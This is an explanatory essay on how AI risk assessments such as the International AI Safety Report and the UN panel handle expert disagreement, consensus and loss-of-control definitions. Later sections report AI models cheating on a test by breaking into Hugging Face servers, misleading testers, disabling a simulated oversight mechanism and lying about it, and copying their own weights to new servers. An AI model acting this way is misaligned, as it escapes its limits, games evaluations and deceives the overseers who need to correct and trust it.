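# Scientific assessments that record agreement and disagreement among AI experts

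## The assessments and the disagreement they address

A scientific assessment is a document in which experts review existing research on a question for policymakers. The experts do no new research and do not tell governments which policy to choose. Governments have used such assessments in climate policy for decades, and since November 2023 they have commissioned or hosted several on advanced AI. The longest-running is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The Singapore Consensus, a list of agreed priorities for AI safety research, first appeared in May 2025. The newest series comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the United Nations General Assembly set up in August 2025.

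Such assessments are awkward to write because ministers want to know what scientists think about the worst things AI could do, and scientists disagree about this, often in public and sometimes rudely.

### Who disagrees with whom

The public argument is about catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human power over events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). The same article reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, told a Toronto audience that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor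 Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He wants companies to stop building ever more capable systems, according to CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would come to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and a member of the UN Panel, has not dismissed the risk, but she said in September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts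 warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*).

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition of the Safety Report, traced much of the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast the technology will advance. Some contributors thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Tests of existing systems cannot settle these questions, so two researchers could accept every result to date and still give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Bengio made much the same point at the New York event where Barral spoke. According to The Straits Times, he distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate",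 and said experts disagree about the extrapolation.

People on both sides of the split also contributed to the Safety Report. Hinton was a Senior Adviser on both full editions, and Christiano was one on the interim edition until he left for a US government post. Narayanan has advised on all three editions, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the two full ones. LeCun is not listed in any edition. On a page introducing the whole document, the contributors to the first full edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

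### General-purpose AI, loss of control and the evidence dilemma

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the second full edition as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. This includes chatbots that answer questions, write code and produce images, but not programs that only play chess or only read X-rays. It also includes AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Bengio's team chose this restriction in 2024 because general-purpose AI had advanced unusually fast and researchers understood its risks less well than those of older systems. The UN Panel has a wider mandate, which covers all non-military AI.

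Experts disagree more sharply about loss of control than about any other risk. Bengio's 2025 report defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report records that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the passage.

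The UN Panel defines loss of control differently. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses the term for any case where people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or stop it. Unlike the Safety Report's definition, this one does not require that control be hard to regain, which affects how real events are classified. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told the models to do this; they were trying to cheat on the test, as Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) recounts. People then stopped them. This was not a loss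 of control under the Safety Report's definition, because the people in charge had a way to regain control and used it. One could argue that it was a loss of control under the UN Panel's definition for as long as it lasted. A minister who reads both documents might conclude that the scientists had changed their minds, when part of the change is in the wording. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

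The Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of several companies that tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, but added safeguards even though they had no proof of danger. The evidence may also be getting harder to collect, because models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

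The dilemma affects the assessments too. The text of the first full edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published early results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on hard tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished, and admitted that he was among the experts who until recently had thought one of those results out of reach.

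UN officials state the dilemma with a different emphasis. On the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, they warn that governments depend on science to regulate AI well, but that firm findings may come too late to use. This summary leaves out the drawbacks of acting too soon, which someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would want included.

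### The Bletchley commission

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present issued a declaration singling out risks from frontier AI, including misuse, problems of control and cyberattacks, and they agreed to support a report on the state of the science. Britain started the work and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio has long worked with, supplied more staff. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that it mattered to him that the government had agreed to leave the scientists completely independent.

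Governments could still influence the text through an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its members, who commented first on the scope of the report and then on a full draft. The OECD joined the nominating bodies for the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, the nominating bodies were 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The writing team decides how to use the panel's advice. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other individual contributor or any government that supported it.

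Bengio's team delivered the interim edition within six months, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition just before the Paris summit of February 2025. Yearly editions soon proved too infrequent, so the team published a short Key Update in October 2025. Bengio explained that capabilities had kept moving in the nine months since the full report and the shared understanding of risks had to keep up (AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). A second update, in November, covered risk management and technical safeguards. It found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well those frameworks worked (AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India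 (AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)). It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left the broader concerns to other bodies and named the UN Panel as one.

### The documents in order

The Singapore Consensus only loosely fits the definition of a scientific assessment. Its contributors say which AI safety research should come first, which they can do without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The revision, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has chapters on controlling highly capable systems and on societal resilience. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, starting with "least privilege" (give an agent no more access than its task requires) and ending with human oversight.

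The UN Panel has the most formal standing of the three. The General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They serve in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel must give the Assembly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports every year, with thematic briefs in between. UN officials neither review nor approve its findings.

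| Date | Document | Commissioning body | Contributors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim edition | Governments at the Bletchley summit, with a UK secretariat | 75 experts | What is known, and what is in dispute, about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI? |
| January 2025 | Safety Report, first full edition | As above | 96 experts | What can general-purpose AI do, what are its risks, and what techniques reduce them? |
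| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Singapore, as host | AI researchers | Which AI safety research should come first? |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | As for the Safety Report | Safety Report team | What has changed since January 2025? |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | As for the Safety Report | Safety Report team | How well do risk management and technical safeguards work? |
| February 2026 | Safety Report, second full edition | As for the Safety Report | Over 100 experts | The same three questions as in 2025, for emerging risks only |
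| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel, preliminary report | UN General Assembly | 40 members | What are the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, across seven domains? |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, revised | Singapore AI Safety Institute, as publisher | AI researchers | Which research should come first, and how should organisations manage AI agents? |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel, first thematic brief | UN General Assembly | 40 members | What does the Hugging Face incident reveal about the risk of losing control? |

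The head counts cover different groups. The Safety Report's totals include government nominees and senior advisers who only commented on drafts, and the team that wrote the 2026 edition had a little over 30 members. The UN Panel's count of 40 includes only members of the Panel.

Scientists published more texts in the autumn of 2026, but none belongs in the table. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body (The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026)). That call is advocacy, which an assessment is supposed to avoid. On 10 November, a panel under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published the third report of AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI every five years. The 127-page report is a serious expert review, but a university convened the panel and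 no government asked for the report. The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). News coverage from those weeks shows no sign of a third Key Update.

The UN Panel's next annual report is to inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. No date has been announced for the third edition of the Safety Report. Each edition so far has come out in time for an AI summit, and the next summit opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. If that pattern holds, the third edition will come out in the first half of 2027.

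## What consensus means in a scientific assessment

The 2025 Safety Report carries the names of contributors who disagreed on major questions. People use the word "consensus" in at least four senses, and whether the report represents a consensus depends on which one is meant.

### Four senses of the word

In the strictest sense, consensus is unanimity, meaning that every member of a panel believes the statement. A looser sense requires only a large majority and allows for a few members who think the statement is false. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) seems to use this looser sense when it defines scientific consensus as "a general agreement among experts in a scientific field" that rests on evidence gathered over time. Bodies that write technical standards usually require only the absence of sustained objection, so a statement passes if no one is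 still objecting when the discussion ends, even if some members have private doubts. A whole panel may also accept a text without agreeing on why it is right or what follows from it.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a consensus, and Miller reviews their positions in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. For Tucker, a consensus exists only if no expert dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict, because someone in a large enough field will always dissent. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, but that does not make the question open. Fuller counts a consensus as genuine only if the group reached it together, using shared standards of evidence. If people hold the same belief for separate reasons, as strangers answering a poll might, he calls their consensus accidental. On his view, a text that everyone accepts for different reasons is not a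 genuine consensus.

Suppose a government asks ten experts for one sentence about the chance of a severe loss of control by 2050. One of them puts the chance at 0.1%, one at 2%, two at 5%, three at 10%, two at 20% and one at 50%. Nobody changes their mind during the meeting. The expert at 2% thinks 5% is too high but would accept it. The expert at 0.1% would object to 5% but accept 1%, because he knows his own figure is rough.

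| What the panel requires of a sentence | The strongest sentence it can publish |
|---|---|
| Every member believes it | "The chance is at least 0.1%." |
| At least eight of the ten believe it | "The chance is at least 5%." |
| No member keeps objecting | "The chance is at least 1%." |
| Every member can accept it, for whatever reason | "Better ways of detecting a loss of control would be valuable." |

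The same ten opinions produce a figure of 50% by majority and 1% by unanimity. The 1% figure depends on temperament as much as on evidence. The panel would have published 5% if the most sceptical expert had been more easygoing, and 0.1% if he had been more stubborn. All ten experts signed the sentence about detection, but the sceptic signed because he expects better detectors to find nothing, and the expert who estimated 50% signed because she wants a warning.

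A minister who read any one of these sentences would not learn that one of the ten experts puts the probability at 50%. The panel could tell her by reporting that estimates ran from 0.1% to 50%, with seven of the ten between 5% and 20%. All ten experts could accept this as an accurate account of their views, even though it records their disagreement. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, gave governments a similar account of disagreement about loss of control in 2025, but it used words instead of figures and did not say how many experts held each view.

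### How the IPCC settles its text

A decision rule is the procedure that settles what an assessment says when its contributors disagree. The best-known is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to review climate science. The IPCC has since completed six full assessments. It uses one procedure for the long chapters and another for the short summary that ministers read.

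Governments and organisations nominate experts to the IPCC, and a bureau of senior scientists picks the authors for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and sexes. Each author joins one of three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Teams then write the chapters, and outside reviewers comment on them in several rounds. According to Bommasani, authors who disagree are supposed to argue until they reach a reasoned agreement, and they do not vote. Before the sixth assessment, the IPCC told chapter teams to seek the "full range of views". Hulme writes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that it did not say exactly what this meant or how to do it.

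Governments take part at the end. Each working group drafts a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates go through it with the scientists until both sides accept every line. The scientists can veto a change that misstates the science. This is close to consensus as the absence of sustained objection, with governments among those who may object. Hulme describes conflicts in which governments thought the scientists' picture of climate risks was too subjective and threatened their interests. He notes that this can be read simply as self-interest or as a real disagreement about where science stops and politics starts.

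In return for the line-by-line session, scientists get a summary whose content governments are not supposed to reopen in UN climate negotiations once they have endorsed it. A delegate who dislikes a finding therefore has to contest it before publication. It is less clear how well the process preserves dissent. Bommasani writes that IPCC reports may set out alternative interpretations and include comments from authors or reviewers who disagree. But Hulme writes that although the rules allow a formal minority report on the summary, dissenters rarely file one.

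IPCC authors describe the remaining uncertainty in calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary with two scales. The first scale expresses confidence, in five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). The second scale expresses probability. "Likely" means a chance of 66 to 100 per cent, "very likely" 90 to 100 per cent, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66 per cent. Because the range for "likely" includes the range for "very likely", a reader who sees "likely" cannot tell whether the authors meant 70 per cent or 95.

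The confidence scale lets authors include findings they are unsure of. The sixth assessment, for example, reported low confidence in estimates of how much thawing permafrost will add to warming. The probability scale works less well when experts are split into two camps. Suppose five authors put the probability of an event at 10% and five put it at 90%. The average is 50%, or "about as likely as not", which none of the ten believes. They would have to report low agreement and describe both views in prose.

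### Who decides in the Safety Report

Bengio's team gave governments no such vote. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then assembled a full draft and sent it to the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

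The writers also have a good deal of freedom over sources, and can cite papers that have not passed peer review. Bommasani, who has helped write both full editions, says the writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how open its authors are about methods, limitations and opposing views. This freedom suits a field where important results often appear first as preprints or company reports, but it makes the assessment depend more on the writers' judgement.

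Neither a delegate nor a senior adviser can strike out a sentence under these rules. Hinton and Narayanan could object to the same paragraph on loss of control, for opposite reasons, and the writers could leave it unchanged. So the procedure doesn't make the text a consensus in any of the four senses. The writers may still report a consensus among researchers if they find one. In the 2025 edition, for example, they described a high-level consensus that governments should judge openly released AI models by marginal risk, meaning the risk that openness adds to existing risk. Experts who accept this can still disagree about how large the added risk is. Bommasani calls this kind of work evidence synthesis and distinguishes it from consensus formation, in which scientists meet to bring their views closer together.

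Because governments do not approve the report line by line, they can disown its findings more easily. A minister who dislikes a finding can call it the opinion of Bengio's team, and the disclaimer at the front would support her. But the IPCC publishes a full assessment only every five years or more, and Bengio's team probably could not have published two Key Updates in the autumn of 2025 if some thirty governments had been entitled to argue over each line. The UN Panel has its own threshold for including a finding, and the Singapore contributors seek agreement only on research priorities.

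### Why agreement might move governments

The standard explanation of why expert agreement matters, even if governments make their own choices, comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that experts can change what states want, provided they form an "epistemic community". He meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for testing knowledge, and a policy project.

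Haas starts from the premise that governments often do not know where their interests lie. In the 1980s, a government could not work out what it wanted from a treaty on refrigerant gases until somebody had explained what those gases did to the ozone layer. He then assumes that uncertain leaders look for advice, often only after a crisis has disrupted their routines. They need an account of how the problem works and what each course of action would lead to, rather than raw data. An epistemic community can provide that account, and some of its members go on to take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence outlasts the crisis. Officials in several countries who have absorbed the same account begin to define their interests in compatible ways. Haas concludes that these states find it easier to coordinate their policies, even where the balance of power alone would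 not have led them to.

Haas acknowledged that powerful states still limit what experts can achieve, and that governments have reacted differently to the same evidence. Shared knowledge does not always favour cooperation either. Talks on international commodity agreements collapsed after the experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains. The evidence for the theory is also fairly thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not developed much beyond the original special issue, and that most later work looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

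A divided expert community cannot give ministers one account of how a problem works. Haas wrote that where the evidence is ambiguous and experts have "split into contending factions", politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does. By his definition, the scientists who argue about loss of control are not an epistemic community on that question, because they share training and methods, as members of a profession do, but not beliefs about cause and effect. Leaders who already know what they want can pick the faction that agrees with them. Haas notes that leaders sometimes seek advice for this purpose, and that they can blame the experts if the policy fails.

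Adler (1992), in the same special issue, describes a more hopeful case. He studied the American arms-control experts whose ideas were the starting point for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He found that they were several factions that shared common ground against various rivals, and the American government still took their ideas into its negotiations with the Soviet Union. AI scientists who disagree about extinction might likewise influence governments on a narrower matter such as safety testing. The comparison is limited, though, because Adler's factions stood together against outside opponents, while AI scientists are often each other's opponents.

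If influence depends on agreement, experts also have a reason to look more united than they are. Miller cites work by the philosopher John Beatty on communities of experts who hide their internal disputes to protect their reputation and the public's trust in science. Haas's theory does not guard against this because he set out to explain experts' influence and left aside whether their advice was correct.

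### The case against seeking consensus

The most concrete criticism of consensus concerns the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) objected that this range left out the most dangerous part of the problem, the chance that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea at an increasing rate. The range included the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of the article, notes that the upper end of the range was lower and the uncertainty narrower than in the previous assessment, although observations since then had shown that the ice-sheet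 models were inadequate.

The IPCC had partly accounted for fast-flowing ice. RealClimate (2007) set out the calculation for the warmest scenario. The best estimates were 28 centimetres from warming water, 12 from glaciers and minus 3 from the ice sheets, because the IPCC expected Antarctica to gain more from snowfall than Greenland would lose. The IPCC then added the contribution from the faster ice flow of 1993 to 2003, which was between 0 and 0.7 millimetres a year, and assumed that it would continue at the same rate. Over a century, this adds at most 7 centimetres to the total of 37. The calculation left out any further acceleration of the ice flow, which was what worried people.

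Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed the drive for consensus. They argued that experts who must agree tend to settle on outcomes they can quantify, and that policymakers then focus on the numbers, while few of them read the chapters that contain the warnings. They give an earlier example. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Some scientists worried about the omission, but the assessments generally played it down until 1985, when researchers reported an ozone hole over Antarctica that the missing reactions turned out to explain.

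*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply published the following January, disputed the claim by Oppenheimer and colleagues that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk, and accused them of "several misleading statements". The IPCC can be partly defended, because nobody had an ice-sheet model that could reproduce what satellites were showing, and a glaciologist writing alone would have faced the same gap. She could, however, have asked colleagues for their best estimates and published the spread, which is one of the alternatives Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed. A large team that must agree on a number probably finds this harder, because a rough expert guess is easier to attack than a model's output. The consensus rule may well have obscured how little was known about ice, although it did not cause that ignorance. Oppenheimer and colleagues also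 suggested short special reports from smaller groups, perhaps from competing teams, and a full assessment no more than once a decade.

Focusing policymakers on an estimate can also help. Hulme points to the IPCC's early estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. Scholars who studied that range credited it with keeping the scientific terms of the policy debate stable. Negotiators can work with a stable range, but they need to know what it leaves out.

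Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue against the idea that scientists need to be unanimous, or nearly so, to have authority. They call this standard "pernicious" because it damages scientific deliberation and makes it less transparent. The standard also helps opponents of an assessment. Hulme observes that many of the IPCC's critics agree with its defenders that properly conducted science ends in unanimity. If that were right, the critics would need only one credible dissenter to discredit the whole assessment. In the foreword to the IPCC's first assessment, its co-chair John Houghton admitted that the writers had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions, but still called the text an authoritative statement of what scientists thought.

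Beatty and Moore argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority the majority cannot simply dismiss improves that discussion. They still want scientists to be able to speak as a group, so they adapt the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's distinction between what a group accepts as its view and what each member believes. The sceptic on the invented panel could agree to let "at least 5%" stand as the panel's position, on the understanding that his objection had received a fair hearing and that he still held it. He would be agreeing partly to the content and partly to the procedure. A minister would then know the panel's answer and also know that one serious person rejected it.

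This works only if the minority view is worth hearing, and someone has to judge whether it is. It also leaves open when outsiders should take agreement as a sign of knowledge. Miller suggests three tests: the experts should mean the same thing by their terms, different kinds of evidence should support the same conclusion, and the people who agree should differ in background and interests. He argues that if tobacco companies had paid for every study of passive smoking, even a unanimous finding that it was harmless would deserve little trust. AI assessments already have trouble with the first test, since the Safety Report and the UN Panel define loss of control differently.

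### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani's paper defends trying for consensus anyway. He argues that many people produce evidence on AI policy and the Safety Report collects it well, but that nobody had the job of helping scientists agree when he wrote, before the UN Panel existed. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to take on that job. The pilots he proposes include a standing working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

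He gives three answers to the objection that AI researchers are too divided. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, he writes, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who disagree about fundamentals can often agree on something useful, such as the need for better measurements. And where they cannot agree on an answer, they may agree on a procedure for finding one, as researchers did with marginal risk. He proposes starting with the technical questions of which tests of AI models to trust and which models a law should cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order decided which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and researchers still dispute whether that is a good proxy for risk.

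This is a reasonable answer to the claim that consensus is impossible, though the climate comparison is its weakest part. Climate scientists could check their models against a lengthening temperature record, whereas much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe concerns systems that do not exist yet and what society will do about them. Bommasani says even less in reply to those who think pursuing consensus does harm. He accepts Oppenheimer and colleagues' point that it can obscure extreme possibilities, and he adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A process that began with model tests and legal thresholds might produce real agreement on those subjects but leave governments knowing no more about the chance of catastrophe. His surveys could help, because they would show how many researchers hold each view without requiring them to agree.

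## How contested risks changed between editions, 2024 to 2026

Across the three editions of the Safety Report and the two Key Updates, some risks look better established in the later texts, some look smaller, and some no longer appear. New scientific findings explain only part of these changes.

### Three reasons why an edition changes

The simplest reason for an assessment to change its description of a risk between editions is new evidence, such as an experiment or newly collected data, that would lead any careful writer to revise the text in the same direction. The description can also change because the team adds or drops a subject, even though the risk itself is no larger or smaller than before. New authors may also weigh the same studies differently, or just prefer other words.

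The contributor lists help to show whether a change in the text could have come from a change of authors. All 17 writers of Bengio's interim edition returned for the January 2025 edition and 13 others joined them, so none of the changes between those two texts happened because a dissenter had left the writing team. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, of whom only 13 had worked on the previous edition. Of the nine people with the largest roles (lead writers, chapter leads and core writers), only Philip Fox was from the 2025 team. But 23 of the 24 senior advisers, who comment on drafts, had served in 2025. Between January 2025 and February 2026 the evidence, the scope and the authors all changed, so it is often hard to tell which of these led to a change in wording.

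### Five contested matters

The table summarizes each edition's main statement on five issues. One is the open release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download and modify an "open-weight" model, while a company that keeps the weights closed can control who uses its model. The January 2025 entries on biology, jobs and pace come from the note on OpenAI's o3 model that Bengio added just before publication.

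| | May 2024 | January 2025 | Key Updates, autumn 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | It could emerge as AI advances, but researchers debate how likely it is. | Some experts find it implausible, some likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention. | Some models can recognise tests and mislead testers. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. | Today's systems "lack the capabilities" for it, though the abilities that matter are growing. |
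| Biological weapons | AI-enabled attacks could emerge, but researchers debate how likely they are. | Advances in science and programming skills have already produced more evidence of the risk. | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", though the evidence is limited and contested. | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions. It is hard to assess how far material barriers still stop people. |
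| Jobs | Large-scale impacts could emerge, but researchers debate how likely they are. | Impacts are still "potential", and o3's results are relevant to them. | Many people use AI at work, but total effects on jobs and wages remain limited. | Overall employment shows no effect. Demand for early-career workers may be falling in some exposed occupations. |
| Open weights | No section of its own. | Governments should judge open models by the risk that openness adds. | Open models lag less than a year behind the best closed ones, and their safeguards are immature. | Developers cannot recall an open model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. |
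| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown by far the most likely course, and others think extremely rapid progress possible or likely. | The pace "may remain high or even accelerate". | Recent gains come mainly from teaching models to reason step by step. | By 2030 progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate. |

Experts' disagreement about loss of control has hardly changed. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that expert opinion "varies greatly". Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

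The evidence about existing models grew between editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers. The February 2026 edition listed more examples. Researchers told one model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In another laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Bengio said at the launch that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

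New evidence almost certainly explains this change, because the experiments exist regardless of who writes about them. But the writers might have given these studies less space if Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had not joined them in 2025. The explanation of why experts disagree also changed. The 2024 edition stressed what society would do to limit the risks, how well that would work and how fast AI would advance. The 2026 edition named future capabilities, whether AI systems would be inclined to use them harmfully, and how people would deploy the systems. No study published in between shows that the second explanation is better, so the change probably reflects how the new team organised the subject.

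The statements on biological weapons changed more. One study found that o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Early "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone, found little or no effect, but their samples were small and the models soon became outdated. A later study, reported in Anthropic's own documentation for its Claude Opus 4 model, found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a bioweapon. Bengio and colleagues wrote that larger studies are needed to confirm such results.

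New evidence is again clearly the main reason for the change, but it covers only part of the question. Researchers who tested the real task might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and much of the relevant data is classified. Experts therefore argue less now about whether a model can provide enough knowledge to help a novice, and more about whether lack of knowledge is what holds the novice back. Because a novice would still have to buy the equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, a sceptic can accept every result in the 2026 chapter and still think the risk is small.

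The new evidence on jobs was mostly reassuring. The 2024 edition listed large-scale labour market effects alongside biological attacks and loss of control as risks that could emerge. The 2026 edition cited national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Some groups still saw losses. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In the most exposed American occupations, employment fell for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones, and British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their junior hiring.

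New evidence explains the change on this matter more clearly than on the other four. It changed the description of AI's present effects on employment, but economists still disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Employment figures from the first three years after ChatGPT's release cannot settle either question.

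The series began covering open-weight models because its scope changed, and Bengio listed the subject among the additions in his 2025 foreword. The evidence came later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (the second Key Update), estimated that open models lagged behind closed ones by less than a year and found that the gap had shortened. They also reported that methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge can fail after it is retrained on fewer than 100 examples. Removing harmful material from the training data seems to work better. If a closed model needs special safeguards against biological misuse today, these figures suggest that an open model of similar ability could follow within a year, and its users could remove the safeguards.

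The 2025 edition covers open weights in the chapter on risks, while the 2026 edition covers them in the chapter on managing risks. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the move. It may only be tidier organisation, the sort of change that new lead writers make.

The Key Update of October 2025 recorded fast progress on tests. On an exam of very hard questions from over 100 subjects, models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, while the best models managed about 26% by August 2025. Within a year, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from 18 minutes to over two hours. The update also reported weaker results. In a simulated software company, the best agents finished only 30% of 175 office tasks, and one study found that scores could drop by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

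This evidence made an immediate halt look less likely, but it doesn't explain why the 2026 edition presented the question differently. The 2024 edition described two camps of experts. The 2026 edition presented four scenarios from the OECD and called them all plausible, but gave none a probability. It no longer described the experts who expect a slowdown as a camp, and readers cannot tell how many experts still think a slowdown is most likely. Bengio wrote that the team added scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes. The team therefore seems to have chosen to change the presentation, though it is hard to say whether the new writers or Bengio wanted this.

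The forecasts are more informative about disagreement. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%.

### From "minor and major" to "some points"

The interim edition said that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, what its risks are and how to reduce them. The January 2025 edition repeated the phrase. In the February 2026 edition, the corresponding sentence began "While contributors differ on some points, they share the belief" that open scientific discussion of AI is necessary. This version changed "we" to "they", dropped the word "major" and moved the disagreement into a subordinate clause. The interim edition also ended with a section called "Differing views",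 which neither full edition has.

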